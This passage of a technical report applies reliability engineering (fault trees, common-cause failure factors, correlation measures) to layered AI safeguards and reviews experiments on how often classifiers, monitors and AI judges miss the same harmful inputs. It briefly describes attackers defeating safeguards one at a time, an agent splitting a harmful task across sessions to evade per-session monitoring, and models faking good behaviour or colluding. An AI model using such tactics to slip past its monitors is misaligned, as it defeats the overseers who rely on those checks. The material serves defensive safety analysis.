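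These formulas describe averages over all the safeguards that developers might have built. A particular pair may do better or worse than average, and nobody can observe θ(x) directly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers have to measure how much failures overlap in the system they actually built.

### Safeguards with different weak spots

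Safeguards of different kinds may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams deliberately develop by different methods. If A and B have difficulties θA and θB, and overall miss rates mA and mB, then

joint miss rate = mA × mB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and A and B fail together less often than independence predicts.

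In the example above, suppose each safeguard instead has trouble with a different 1% of inputs. Each misses 90% of its own hard inputs and 0.1% of everything else, so each still misses about 1% overall. Both now miss

0.98 × 0.001² + 2 × (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.000019,

or about 1 demand in 53,000. Independence predicts 1 in 10,000, and the pair with the same weak spots missed 1 in 123. Tests of each safeguard alone would give the same scores for both pairs.

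Negative covariance is hard to establish in practice. Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming it in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from one experiment, but the case was rather contrived, and the calculation needed 13 programs written by one method and 29 by another.

Diversity can help even when the covariance is positive. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, so its average isn't either, which means that

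E[θA × θB] ≤ ½ × (E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

Two components of different designs therefore fail together no more often than the average for the two same-design pairs. In a hypothetical example from Littlewood, two components of one design fail together on 9.1% of demands, two of another design on 7.6%, and one of each on 6.6%. The 6.6% is still more than twice the 2.9% expected if the two components failed independently.

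The mixed pair can still be worse than two safeguards like A. If B is much less reliable than A, it may catch fewer of the inputs that A misses than a second safeguard like A would, even though B's weak spots are different.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this to intrusion detectors, programs that watch for break-ins to computer systems. It recommends measuring each detector's miss rate separately for each type of attack, because an overall average doesn't show where the detectors' weak spots overlap. For any type, two detectors cannot both miss an attack more often than the better one misses alone. For the pair with different weak spots, this limits the joint miss rate to 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1%, without assuming that the detectors fail independently. For the pair with the same weak spots, the limit is about 1%, no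 better than one safeguard alone.

### Where alignment techniques overlap

Dung and Mai looked for this kind of overlap among seven techniques for training or designing AI systems so that they don't cause harm:

- **Human feedback:** training rewards the outputs that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
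- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find and alter internal signals linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and training then builds a stronger AI from the combined work.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

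They then chose seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, and used the literature and their own reasoning to judge which techniques each one threatens. The table lists the techniques they marked as vulnerable. They did not settle whether debate's cost threatens it, or whether Scientist AI could cope with capability jumps or collusion.

| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques |
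|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
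| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes. They also fit most easily into how companies already train models, so a developer who combines the most convenient techniques gets the most overlap. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared problems but would cost much more. In the table, debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

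The verdicts are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory and uncertain, and some are inconsistent. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, so it doesn't cover most of the safeguards in the running example.

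Identifying a shared failure mode doesn't measure how strongly two techniques' failures are correlated, since two techniques that are both vulnerable to deceptive models might fail on different ones. To calculate a joint failure rate, an analyst would need to know how often the condition that triggers the shared failure mode arises and how often each technique then fails. The comparison is most useful before an incident, as a list of common causes that deserve some credence.

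### Attackers who make weaknesses coincide

In the difficulty models, harmful demands come from a fixed mix, but an attacker can choose them. OscarD (2025) objects in a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. The adversary can then combine weaknesses that would rarely coincide by chance. A capable enough attacker might get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would be better.

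Suppose an attacker in the running example can see which safeguard stopped each attempt, and can keep a disguise that works while adding another. Finding a disguise that beats the classifier takes 100 attempts on average, followed by 20 more for the monitor and 10 more for the reviewer. The attacker then needs about 130 attempts instead of 20,000, even if the safeguards share no flaw and fail independently on ordinary demands.

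OscarD accepts that less correlated layers can still be very useful, even if each has only a small chance of stopping the attack or adds only modestly to the attacker's effort. How much protection they add depends on what the attacker has to do. Littlewood and Strigini describe several servers, each with its own well-chosen password. Having to guess every password multiplies the attacker's effort by the number of servers, but a defect that opens a back door in every server removes nearly all of that extra work.

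Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a motor controller with three encrypted channels, where an attacker must break two to forge a command. If all three channels share a key, an attacker who has tried a tenth of the possible keys has a 10% chance of success. If each channel has its own randomly chosen key and the attacker tries every guess on all three, the chance of finding at least two keys is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Separate keys can make an attack much harder, but they don't fix a serious weakness in the encryption itself.

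An analyst also needs to know how many attempts came before the one that succeeded. If three independent safeguards together miss one request in 20,000, someone who sends 20,000 unrelated requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, so a single success after that many attempts is little reason to suspect a common cause. Success on the third attempt is much stronger evidence of one, unless the attacker practised elsewhere. The order of the failures can help too. If early attempts passed only the classifier, later ones also passed the monitor, and the last also passed the reviewer, the attacker probably beat the safeguards one at a time. If the first request to pass the classifier also passed everything else, a shared blind spot is more likely.

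## Fault trees and the ranking of safeguards after a failure

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of smaller events that could have caused it. An analyst can include both a shared cause and the safeguards' separate misses in the tree, calculate how likely each is given that harm has occurred, and score how much each safeguard matters. Readers can easily mistake those scores for a ranking of how weak the safeguards are.

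Engineers developed fault tree analysis in US missile programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation gave Apollo an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged NASA from calculating risks again until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up such calculations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became a leading guide.

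### Building a tree

The analyst first chooses a top event, the single outcome to explain. They then ask which immediate causes are necessary and sufficient for it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach basic events, which they don't break down further. Gates connect causes to effects. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

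In the running example, the classifier, monitor and reviewer miss 1%, 5% and 10% of harmful demands, and their misses are independent. Now add a second route to harm. A faulty configuration file labels live traffic as internal testing, so the classifier and monitor skip it and nothing reaches the reviewer. Suppose this error is in force on 1 demand in 10,000. The tree is then:

```
Harm gets through
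└─ OR
   ├─ Configuration error (0.0001)
   └─ AND
      ├─ Classifier misses (0.01)
      ├─ Monitor misses (0.05)
      └─ Reviewer misses (0.10)
```

Choosing a different top event can swap a fault tree's AND and OR gates. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a water line with two valves. If the top event is that no water arrives, one blocked valve or an empty source is enough to cause it, so the gates are OR gates. If the top event is that water arrives when it shouldn't, the source must release water and both valves must let it through, so the gates are AND gates. Similarly, any one of the same three safeguards can wrongly block a harmless request, so an analyst investigating wrongful refusals would need a tree that joins them with an OR gate.

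### Finding the cut sets

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a combination that is not enough. This tree's two minimal cut sets are the configuration error alone and the three misses together. The configuration error plus a miss by the reviewer is also a cut set, but it is not minimal, because the error alone is enough.

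In a larger tree the cut sets can be hard to see. Suppose an analyst had considered each safeguard in turn and put the configuration error, E, under all three. With A, B and C for the three misses, the tree would be

(A or E) and (B or E) and (C or E) = E or (A and B and C).

The algebra on the right shows that event E alone defeats all three safeguards. The method works only if the analyst recognises E as the same event in all three places. If three teams each analyse one safeguard and enter the error under three names, the software treats it as three independent errors. It then calculates the chance of harm as about 1 in 19,700 demands, when it should be about 1 in 6,700.

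The analyst gets the correct figure by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results, which gives 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00015. Adding counts a demand twice when the error is in force and all three safeguards would have missed the demand anyway, but that happens on only 5 demands in a billion. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this approximation accurate when basic events have probabilities below about 0.1.

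Some fault trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, so software often discards any with a calculated probability below a cutoff such as one in a trillion. This can hide failures that have a common cause. If five safeguards each miss 1 demand in 1,000 and the tree treats them as independent, the calculated probability that all five fail together is far below the cutoff. The software would discard that cut set even if a common cause missing from the tree made the joint failure quite likely.

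### Reading the tree backwards

After harm occurs, the probability of the configuration error is its share of the total probability of harm, 0.0001/0.00015 ≈ 67%. The other 33% is the probability that all three safeguards missed even though the configuration was correct.

The probability for a single safeguard takes more care. Here a separate miss by the classifier means that it would have missed this request even if nobody had disabled it. That could be true whether or not the configuration error was in force, so the probability that the classifier would have missed and harm occurred is

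0.01 × (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.000051.

Dividing by 0.00015 gives 34%. The same calculation for the others gives this table.

| Event | Before any harm | After harm | After harm, error confirmed | After harm, error ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | 0.01% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate miss by the classifier | 1% | 34% | 1% | 100% |
| Separate miss by the monitor | 5% | 37% | 5% | 100% |
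| Separate miss by the reviewer | 10% | 40% | 10% | 100% |

This is explaining away again: once the analyst confirms the error, each safeguard's probability returns to its starting value.

All three separate misses contribute to the harm in the same 33% of cases, so the reviewer's 40% doesn't mean that the reviewer is more likely to have contributed. The remaining 7 percentage points are cases where the configuration error caused the harm and the reviewer would also have missed it.

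The analyst can often settle the question with one test request, because a configuration error usually stays in place until someone fixes it. If a new, unrelated harmful request also gets past every safeguard, the odds in favour of the error rise from 2:1 to about 40,000:1, since three working safeguards would let such a request through only once in 20,000 tries. If a safeguard blocks the request and nobody has changed the configuration since the incident, the error wasn't the cause.

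### Turning the tree into a Bayesian network

Calculating these probabilities by hand is impractical when a tree has dozens of events. *Improving the analysis of dependable systems* (2001) shows that any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Standard software can then calculate the probability of any event, given what the analyst has observed.

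Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, set out the conversion:

1. Make one node for each basic event and give it that event's prior probability. An event that appears in several places in the tree still gets only one node.
2. Make one node for each gate. For an AND gate, the table gives probability 1 if all the causes are present and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, it gives 1 if at least one is present.
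3. Draw the arrows along the lines of the tree, from causes to effects.

The analyst then sets "harm gets through" to true and reads off the new probabilities of the basic events.

The component that fails more often isn't always the one more likely to have failed in a given accident. Portinale and Bobbio's analysis of an industrial controller gives an example. The controller has three channels, each with an input unit, a processor and an output unit, and a voting device takes the majority result. After 400,000 hours, an input unit has a 10.6% chance of having failed and an output unit 9.3%. If the whole controller has failed, the order reverses, with 17.2% for an input unit and 20.4% for an output unit. This happens because each processor also receives the signals from the other channels' input units, so the controller tolerates a bad input unit better than a bad output unit.

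A network can also model safeguards whose misses are not independent. In the earlier version of the running example, all three safeguards miss together on 1 demand in 500. If the configuration error occurs at the same rate as before, the probability of the error given harm is only 5%, down from 67% under independence. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore be far too confident that the configuration was at fault.

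Gates in a network can also be probabilistic. Portinale and Bobbio consider a controller with two power supplies and a shared spare that is available 30% of the time. Losing both supplies therefore stops the controller with probability 0.7, whereas with an ordinary gate the probability would be 1. A probabilistic gate could also represent alerts that nobody acts on. If the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and engineers respond in time to 70% of its alerts, 33.5% of harmful actions get past this layer, though only 5% go undetected.

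### Two ways to score a safeguard

Engineers use importance measures to decide which parts of a tree deserve attention. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if a basic event is certain to happen, minus its probability if the basic event cannot happen. For the classifier, that is

(0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.05 × 0.10) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.005.

A basic event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing that event. The classifier's miss appears only in the cut set of three misses, so its score is 0.00005/0.00015 = 0.33.

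| Event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum | Harm rate if the event is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 1.0 | Every harmful demand |
| Classifier misses | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 1 in 196 |
| Monitor misses | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 1 in 909 |
| Reviewer misses | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,667 |

By Birnbaum's measure, the classifier is ten times as important as the reviewer, although the classifier misses only a tenth as often. A safeguard's Birnbaum score here depends on how often the other two both miss, not on its own miss rate. The classifier scores highest because the monitor and reviewer both miss more often than either other pair. If the reviewer missed 50% of demands, its score would stay at 0.0005, while the classifier's would rise fivefold, to 0.025.

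Birnbaum's measure helps a company decide whether it can keep the system running while a safeguard is out of service. Harm gets through once in 196 harmful demands when the classifier is off, and once in 1,667 when the reviewer is away.

The Fussell-Vesely score instead measures how likely it is, given that harm occurred, that an event was part of a combination that produced it. The three safeguards must get the same score, because harm through the AND gate requires all three to miss. Even with the much worse reviewer, each would score 0.71. The miss rates themselves are more informative than either measure for finding the weakest safeguard.

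Neither measure includes the cost of repairs. Halving any one safeguard's miss rate halves the chance that all three miss, which lowers the total risk from 0.00015 to 0.000125, a cut of one sixth. Reducing the classifier's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore has the same effect as reducing the reviewer's from 10% to 5%. If giving the reviewer enough time to do this costs less than retraining the classifier, the company should start with the reviewer. If each repair instead takes one percentage point off a miss rate, repairing the classifier helps most. It eliminates the chance that all three miss, while repairing the monitor cuts that chance by a fifth and repairing the reviewer cuts it by a tenth.

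Halving the chance of the configuration error would cut the total by a third, twice as much as halving any safeguard's miss rate. But the chance of the error is a guess. If the error is in force on only 1 demand in 100,000, it accounts for 17% of the risk, and halving a safeguard's miss rate would reduce the risk more. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability, and that contributions differed so widely that imprecise data hardly affected the ranking. Imprecision may affect the ranking more in a tree with four guessed probabilities.

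They suggest testing such guesses by running the calculation at least 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain probabilities from distributions each time. If several components rely on the same data, the software should draw one value and use it for all of them. Suppose three similar safeguards have the same unknown miss rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Drawing a separate value for each safeguard gives an average chance of 0.1% that all three miss. Drawing one value for all three gives 0.34%, because their miss rates are then always high or low together.

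### Beta and alpha factors

The configuration error was easy to put in the tree because the analyst had thought of it. Engineers also want to allow for common causes that they haven't identified. The simplest way is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. (It has nothing to do with the Beta distribution.) If m identical components each fail with probability p, then approximately

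P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)^m.

Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three components that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a common cause, all three fail together about 1 time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

The common causes they list include check valves that workers installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. An AI safeguard that someone configured wrongly and never tested would be a close equivalent.

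The beta-factor method suits identical components better than it suits a mix of classifier, monitor and human reviewer. The configuration error accounts for about 1% of the classifier's misses, 0.2% of the monitor's and 0.1% of the reviewer's, so no single beta fits all three. An analyst who applied a beta of 1% to the reviewer's miss rate would estimate that the shared cause occurs in 1 in 1,000 demands, which is ten times too high.

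A beta factor also treats every common cause as total. In a group of three, a cause might disable only two. Alpha factors allow for this by recording how many components fail in each event:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k of the m components failed from the same cause. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, give general values from US nuclear plants for 1997–2015. In groups of two, both components failed in 2% of failure events. In groups of three, exactly two failed in 1.4% and all three in 0.5%. The figures for all components failing were roughly half those for 1991–2005.

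Alpha is a fraction of failure events and beta is a fraction of component failures, so an analyst can't swap one for the other. If 20 of 1,000 failure events in pairs of components are double failures, then 40 of the 1,020 component failures are shared. Alpha is 2% (20/1,000), and beta is about 4% (40/1,020).

### How the nuclear records count a coincidence

Under the rules that Ma and Kvarfordt describe, a common-cause failure requires at least two components in the same system of the same plant to fail or deteriorate, close enough in time to threaten the system's task. The failures must also share one cause, and a link must expose the other components in the group to it, so two pumps failing in the same month don't automatically count. The cause can't be the failure of equipment outside the components. If a power cut stops two pumps, analysts represent the power supply separately in the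 tree. A configuration service that all the safeguards rely on should likewise have its own branch, because a general allowance for common causes based on records compiled under these rules wouldn't include its failure.

In doubtful cases, reviewers rate how badly each component had deteriorated, how close together the problems were, and how confident they are that the cause was shared. They can then split one event between several counts. If three components have deteriorated without failing outright, the event might count as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

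For example, the 2006–2020 records of motor-driven pumps that failed to start contain four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures. Ma and Kvarfordt weight the doubtful cases and rescale the counts for pairs of pumps, which gives the equivalent of 1.35 double failures in 146.3 events. Their prior, based on many kinds of component, is equivalent to 0.47 double failures in 22.9 events. Adding the counts, as with the safeguards' test records earlier, gives 1.82 double failures in 169.2 events, or an estimated 1.1%.

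Where failures are rarer, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. For pumps that stopped within their first hour of running, the records contain no common-cause events and 32.5 independent failures, but the estimate is still 0.8%.

The rate of joint failure depends heavily on the component and the cause. For the screens that filter debris from cooling water, extreme conditions outside the plant block both screens of a pair in 15% of blockage events. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate separate values for different causes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. For pumps that fail to start, the general figure is about 1.1%, but it is 3.5% for environmental causes and 1.5% for design faults.

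Separate values for each cause of failure appeal to people assessing a particular event. Industry representatives argued that if investigators know the environment caused a failure, the assessment shouldn't include the risk of shared human errors. Ma and colleagues nevertheless prefer, for now, values that distinguish types of component, because the cause categories often fit poorly with the shortcomings that inspectors assess and the cause-specific values combine data from very different equipment.

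Recorded common-cause events have also become rarer, falling from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make the estimates harder and think a new method may be necessary. *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes a separate data book for Nordic plants, first published in 2016.

AI developers shouldn't borrow the nuclear alpha factors, because AI safeguards miss much more often than nuclear components fail. When components seldom fail, two rarely fail together by chance, so a joint failure is good evidence of a shared cause. In Yang's tests, the rule layer and the AI judge both missed in about 6% of the cases where at least one did. That is three times the general nuclear figure for pairs, but about what chance alone would produce. An analyst estimating an alpha factor for AI safeguards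 has to subtract the joint misses expected by chance.

### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that starting from component failures is too narrow, because accidents also arise from interactions between components that all work as designed. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The probable explanation is that the legs gave off a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software treated it as a sign of landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

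Something similar could happen in the running example. An agent might divide a harmful task into twenty requests, each harmless by itself, and send them in separate sessions. The classifier correctly passes each request, the monitor finds nothing unusual because it covers one session at a time, and the reviewer approves twenty reasonable steps. All three safeguards missed if a miss means failing to stop the eventual harm, but none did if it means departing from the specification. A fault tree made up only of departures from specification therefore has no branch for this accident.

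Practitioners usually answer Leveson's argument by saying that a basic event needn't be a broken part. It can be a human error, a software error or anything else that contributes to the accident. The handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues contains the same answer, though it doesn't discuss the argument. Its example is a working pump that starts at the wrong moment because someone has applied power to it. The handbook also has a "No Miracles" rule, under which the analyst must assume that a component behaves normally if its normal behaviour would contribute to the accident. A fault tree could therefore represent the lander's loss with an AND gate joining the legs' signal to software that treats any such signal as a landing.

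This is a good answer to the claim that fault trees cannot represent interactions, but a weaker one to the worry that analysts won't think of those interactions. Stamatelatos and colleagues accept that a tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Experiments on people's use of fault trees, discussed later, suggest that people easily overlook missing branches. In Leveson's own investigation method, also discussed later, investigators examine how a whole system controlled its hazards.

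Analysts can at least allow for causes they haven't thought of. Portinale and Bobbio do this with a leak probability, the chance that the top event occurs without any of the listed causes, which they set to 1 in 10,000 in their example. With the same leak probability in the running example, the probabilities after harm occurs are 40% for the configuration error, 20% for three separate misses, and 40% for a cause that isn't in the tree.

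## Experiments on whether AI safeguards miss the same inputs

Researchers can measure how often safeguards miss together by giving them the same inputs and counting the joint misses. The method comes from work on separately written programs like those that Eckhardt and Lee modelled. From the late 1970s, some engineers hoped that a majority vote among such programs would be very reliable. The predicted gains depended on the programs failing independently, which nobody checked for years.

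### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

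The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the programs' failure rates, independence predicts that none of them fails on a given input with probability

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, so two or more fail together with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates the programs actually had, that comes to about 126 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. To judge whether chance could explain the excess, they calculated

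z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of tests and K is the number with two or more failures. A z above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Theirs was 100.5.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits picked up at one university are unlikely to explain them. Programs with the same fault also rarely failed on the same input in one case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. An investigator who looks only for the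 same flaw in two safeguards could therefore suspect a pair that rarely fails together and overlook a pair that often does.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of the multi-version method, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers' development process was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, where programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

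Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA team had also compared faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided, so its result was not evidence about independence. Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA-led study that rejected independence for 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. A careless development process is therefore an unlikely explanation for their result. Their own experiment was still limited, as they had acknowledged, to one small application, and they did not claim that the result would hold for others.

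They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. On average, a majority vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

### The phi coefficient

Studies of AI safeguards usually report overlap as a correlation called phi. If two safeguards miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

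φ = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Phi is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the safeguards miss exactly the same inputs. It is negative if each safeguard is more likely to catch an input when the other misses it. In Yang's tests, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, including 5.2% that both missed, so their phi is (0.0518 − 0.0111)/0.0943 = 0.43.

When misses are rare, phi can be small even if two safeguards fail together much more often than they would if they were independent. In the running example, the classifier misses 1% of demands and the monitor misses 5%. If the monitor misses 40% of what the classifier missed, both miss eight times as many demands as they would if they were independent, but phi is only 0.16. Phi can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, so here it could not exceed 0.44 even if the monitor missed everything the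 classifier missed. An analyst should therefore look at the joint miss rate as well.

### Seven defences around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports phi for every pair among seven defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and, for each defence separately, ran an automated search for a version of each request that would get a harmful answer. They repeated this three times. Phi here measures whether the same requests tended to succeed against both defences, even if the successful wordings differed.

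One defence, a guard model trained to classify prompts and responses, let only 3% of requests through. Its phi coefficients with the other six defences were between 0.01 and 0.11, mainly because it missed too few requests for much overlap to show. The fifteen pairs that didn't include it had phi coefficients between 0.49 and 0.65.

Those fifteen figures do not show that the defences share blind spots, because the overlap between two defences was no greater than the overlap between two attacks on the undefended model. When the researchers ran the same search twice against that model, the two sets of successes had an average phi of 0.62. Only five of the fifteen pairs of defences were above that, by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise.

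Differences in how hard requests are to stop can alone produce a phi of this size. Suppose half of all requests are hard to stop and half are easy. Two safeguards each miss 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, and their misses are independent within each half, so phi is zero there. Across all requests, each safeguard misses 50%, and 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% get past both, so phi is (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64.

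To adjust for this, the researchers scored each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the undefended model, then calculated the correlation among requests of similar difficulty. The average phi for the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, which is the 71% reduction mentioned earlier. Individual pairs ended up between 0.002 and 0.268. Difficulty also accounted for most of the correlation in a statistical model of the same data, which predicted an average phi of 0.487 if the defences shared nothing else.

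Difficulty accounted for less than 71% of the overlap in other tests. The share was 34% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, and 48% on Vicuna with another kind of search.

If most of the overlap arises because some requests are difficult to catch, a request that two defences both miss is weak evidence that they share a design flaw, and replacing one of them with a different design may not help.

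Here, a request is "difficult" to stop if the undefended model tends to comply with it, so difficulty measures how often the model's own safety training misses. This mattered in the study's second experiment, where all seven defences faced the same 800 prompts and four returned the model's own response to at least 770 of them. Those four include the two mentioned earlier that never intervened, whose phi with each other was exactly 1. An incident report might list four safeguards that failed together when, in effect, the model's training had failed and the four had done nothing. The researchers recommend running the undefended model on the same prompts, which makes an inactive defence easy to spot.

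Testing the defences separately also overestimated how well they work together. With the guard model excluded, 47% of requests succeeded against every one of the six remaining defences when the search attacked each defence alone, but 57% succeeded when it attacked all six together. The best single defence let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points that the separate tests suggested.

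### Fixed rules and AI judges

Most of the defences around Vicuna did very little, while the guard model blocked nearly everything. Yang studied safeguards that were individually more useful, and found a clear difference between kinds of safeguard pairs. The sample was 1,119 agent actions from three collections, and 560 of those actions were harmful enough to block. A layer of fixed rules and four AI judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, each gave a verdict on every action.

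The table counts a referral to a human as a miss. Its last column gives the number of independent safeguards that would produce the same joint miss rate if each had a miss rate of g, the geometric mean of the pair's two miss rates. This number is ln(joint miss rate)/ln(g). It is 2 for a pair of independent safeguards and 1 for a pair that misses exactly the same actions.

| Type of pair | Joint misses out of 560 | Phi | Equivalent independent layers |
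|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge (4 pairs) | 7 to 14 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 27 to 53 | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 |

The pairs that combined rules with a judge came closest to independence, with no statistically significant correlations. All six correlations between judges were significant, and the four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

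An investigator could use these figures to decide how much a second miss should count against a safeguard. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. When one of them missed an action, the other missed it too in 29 of 59 cases (49%), so the second judge's miss is unsurprising and should count little against it. When the rule layer missed an action, one of those judges missed it in only 7 of 75 cases (9%), which is close to its overall rate. A miss by that judge after the rules have missed should therefore lower trust in it about as much as a miss on any other harmful action.

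Finding no correlation doesn't prove independence. Yang had set a standard for proving it in advance, based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang wanted to show that the true value lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the rules and the OpenAI judge, the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.31 to 10. The separation between layers was also weaker on 558 code snippets from another research team, most of which got past each layer. On these snippets, the rule-and-judge pairs were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

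Yang also looked for the source of the judges' shared misses. Actions with disguised commands, similar to the encoded scripts in the running example, got past both judges in a pair less often than other actions did, although the narrower version of this test rested on at most three joint misses per pair. The actions' difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other safeguards Yang used to score difficulty and how referrals were counted.

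That range reflects a problem with any adjustment for difficulty. If an action counts as difficult because other judges missed it, then actions missed because of a flaw all the judges share will also count as difficult. The adjustment then removes evidence of the shared flaw, which is what an investigator is looking for. Scoring difficulty with an unrelated safeguard avoids this but may be a poor measure of what is hard for a judge. Yang concluded that the data could not separate difficulty from a shared mechanism.

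Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but none of the harmful actions that the new rules caught had got past any combination of three judges. For a company already running three judges, this repair would have improved the rule layer's score without preventing any joint failures in the data.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Yang tested whether using judges from different companies reduces their overlap by running a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions. Its phi was 0.50 with the OpenAI judge and between 0.40 and 0.44 with the three Anthropic judges. These correlations are about as high as those among the Anthropic judges. Its phi with the rule layer was 0.06.

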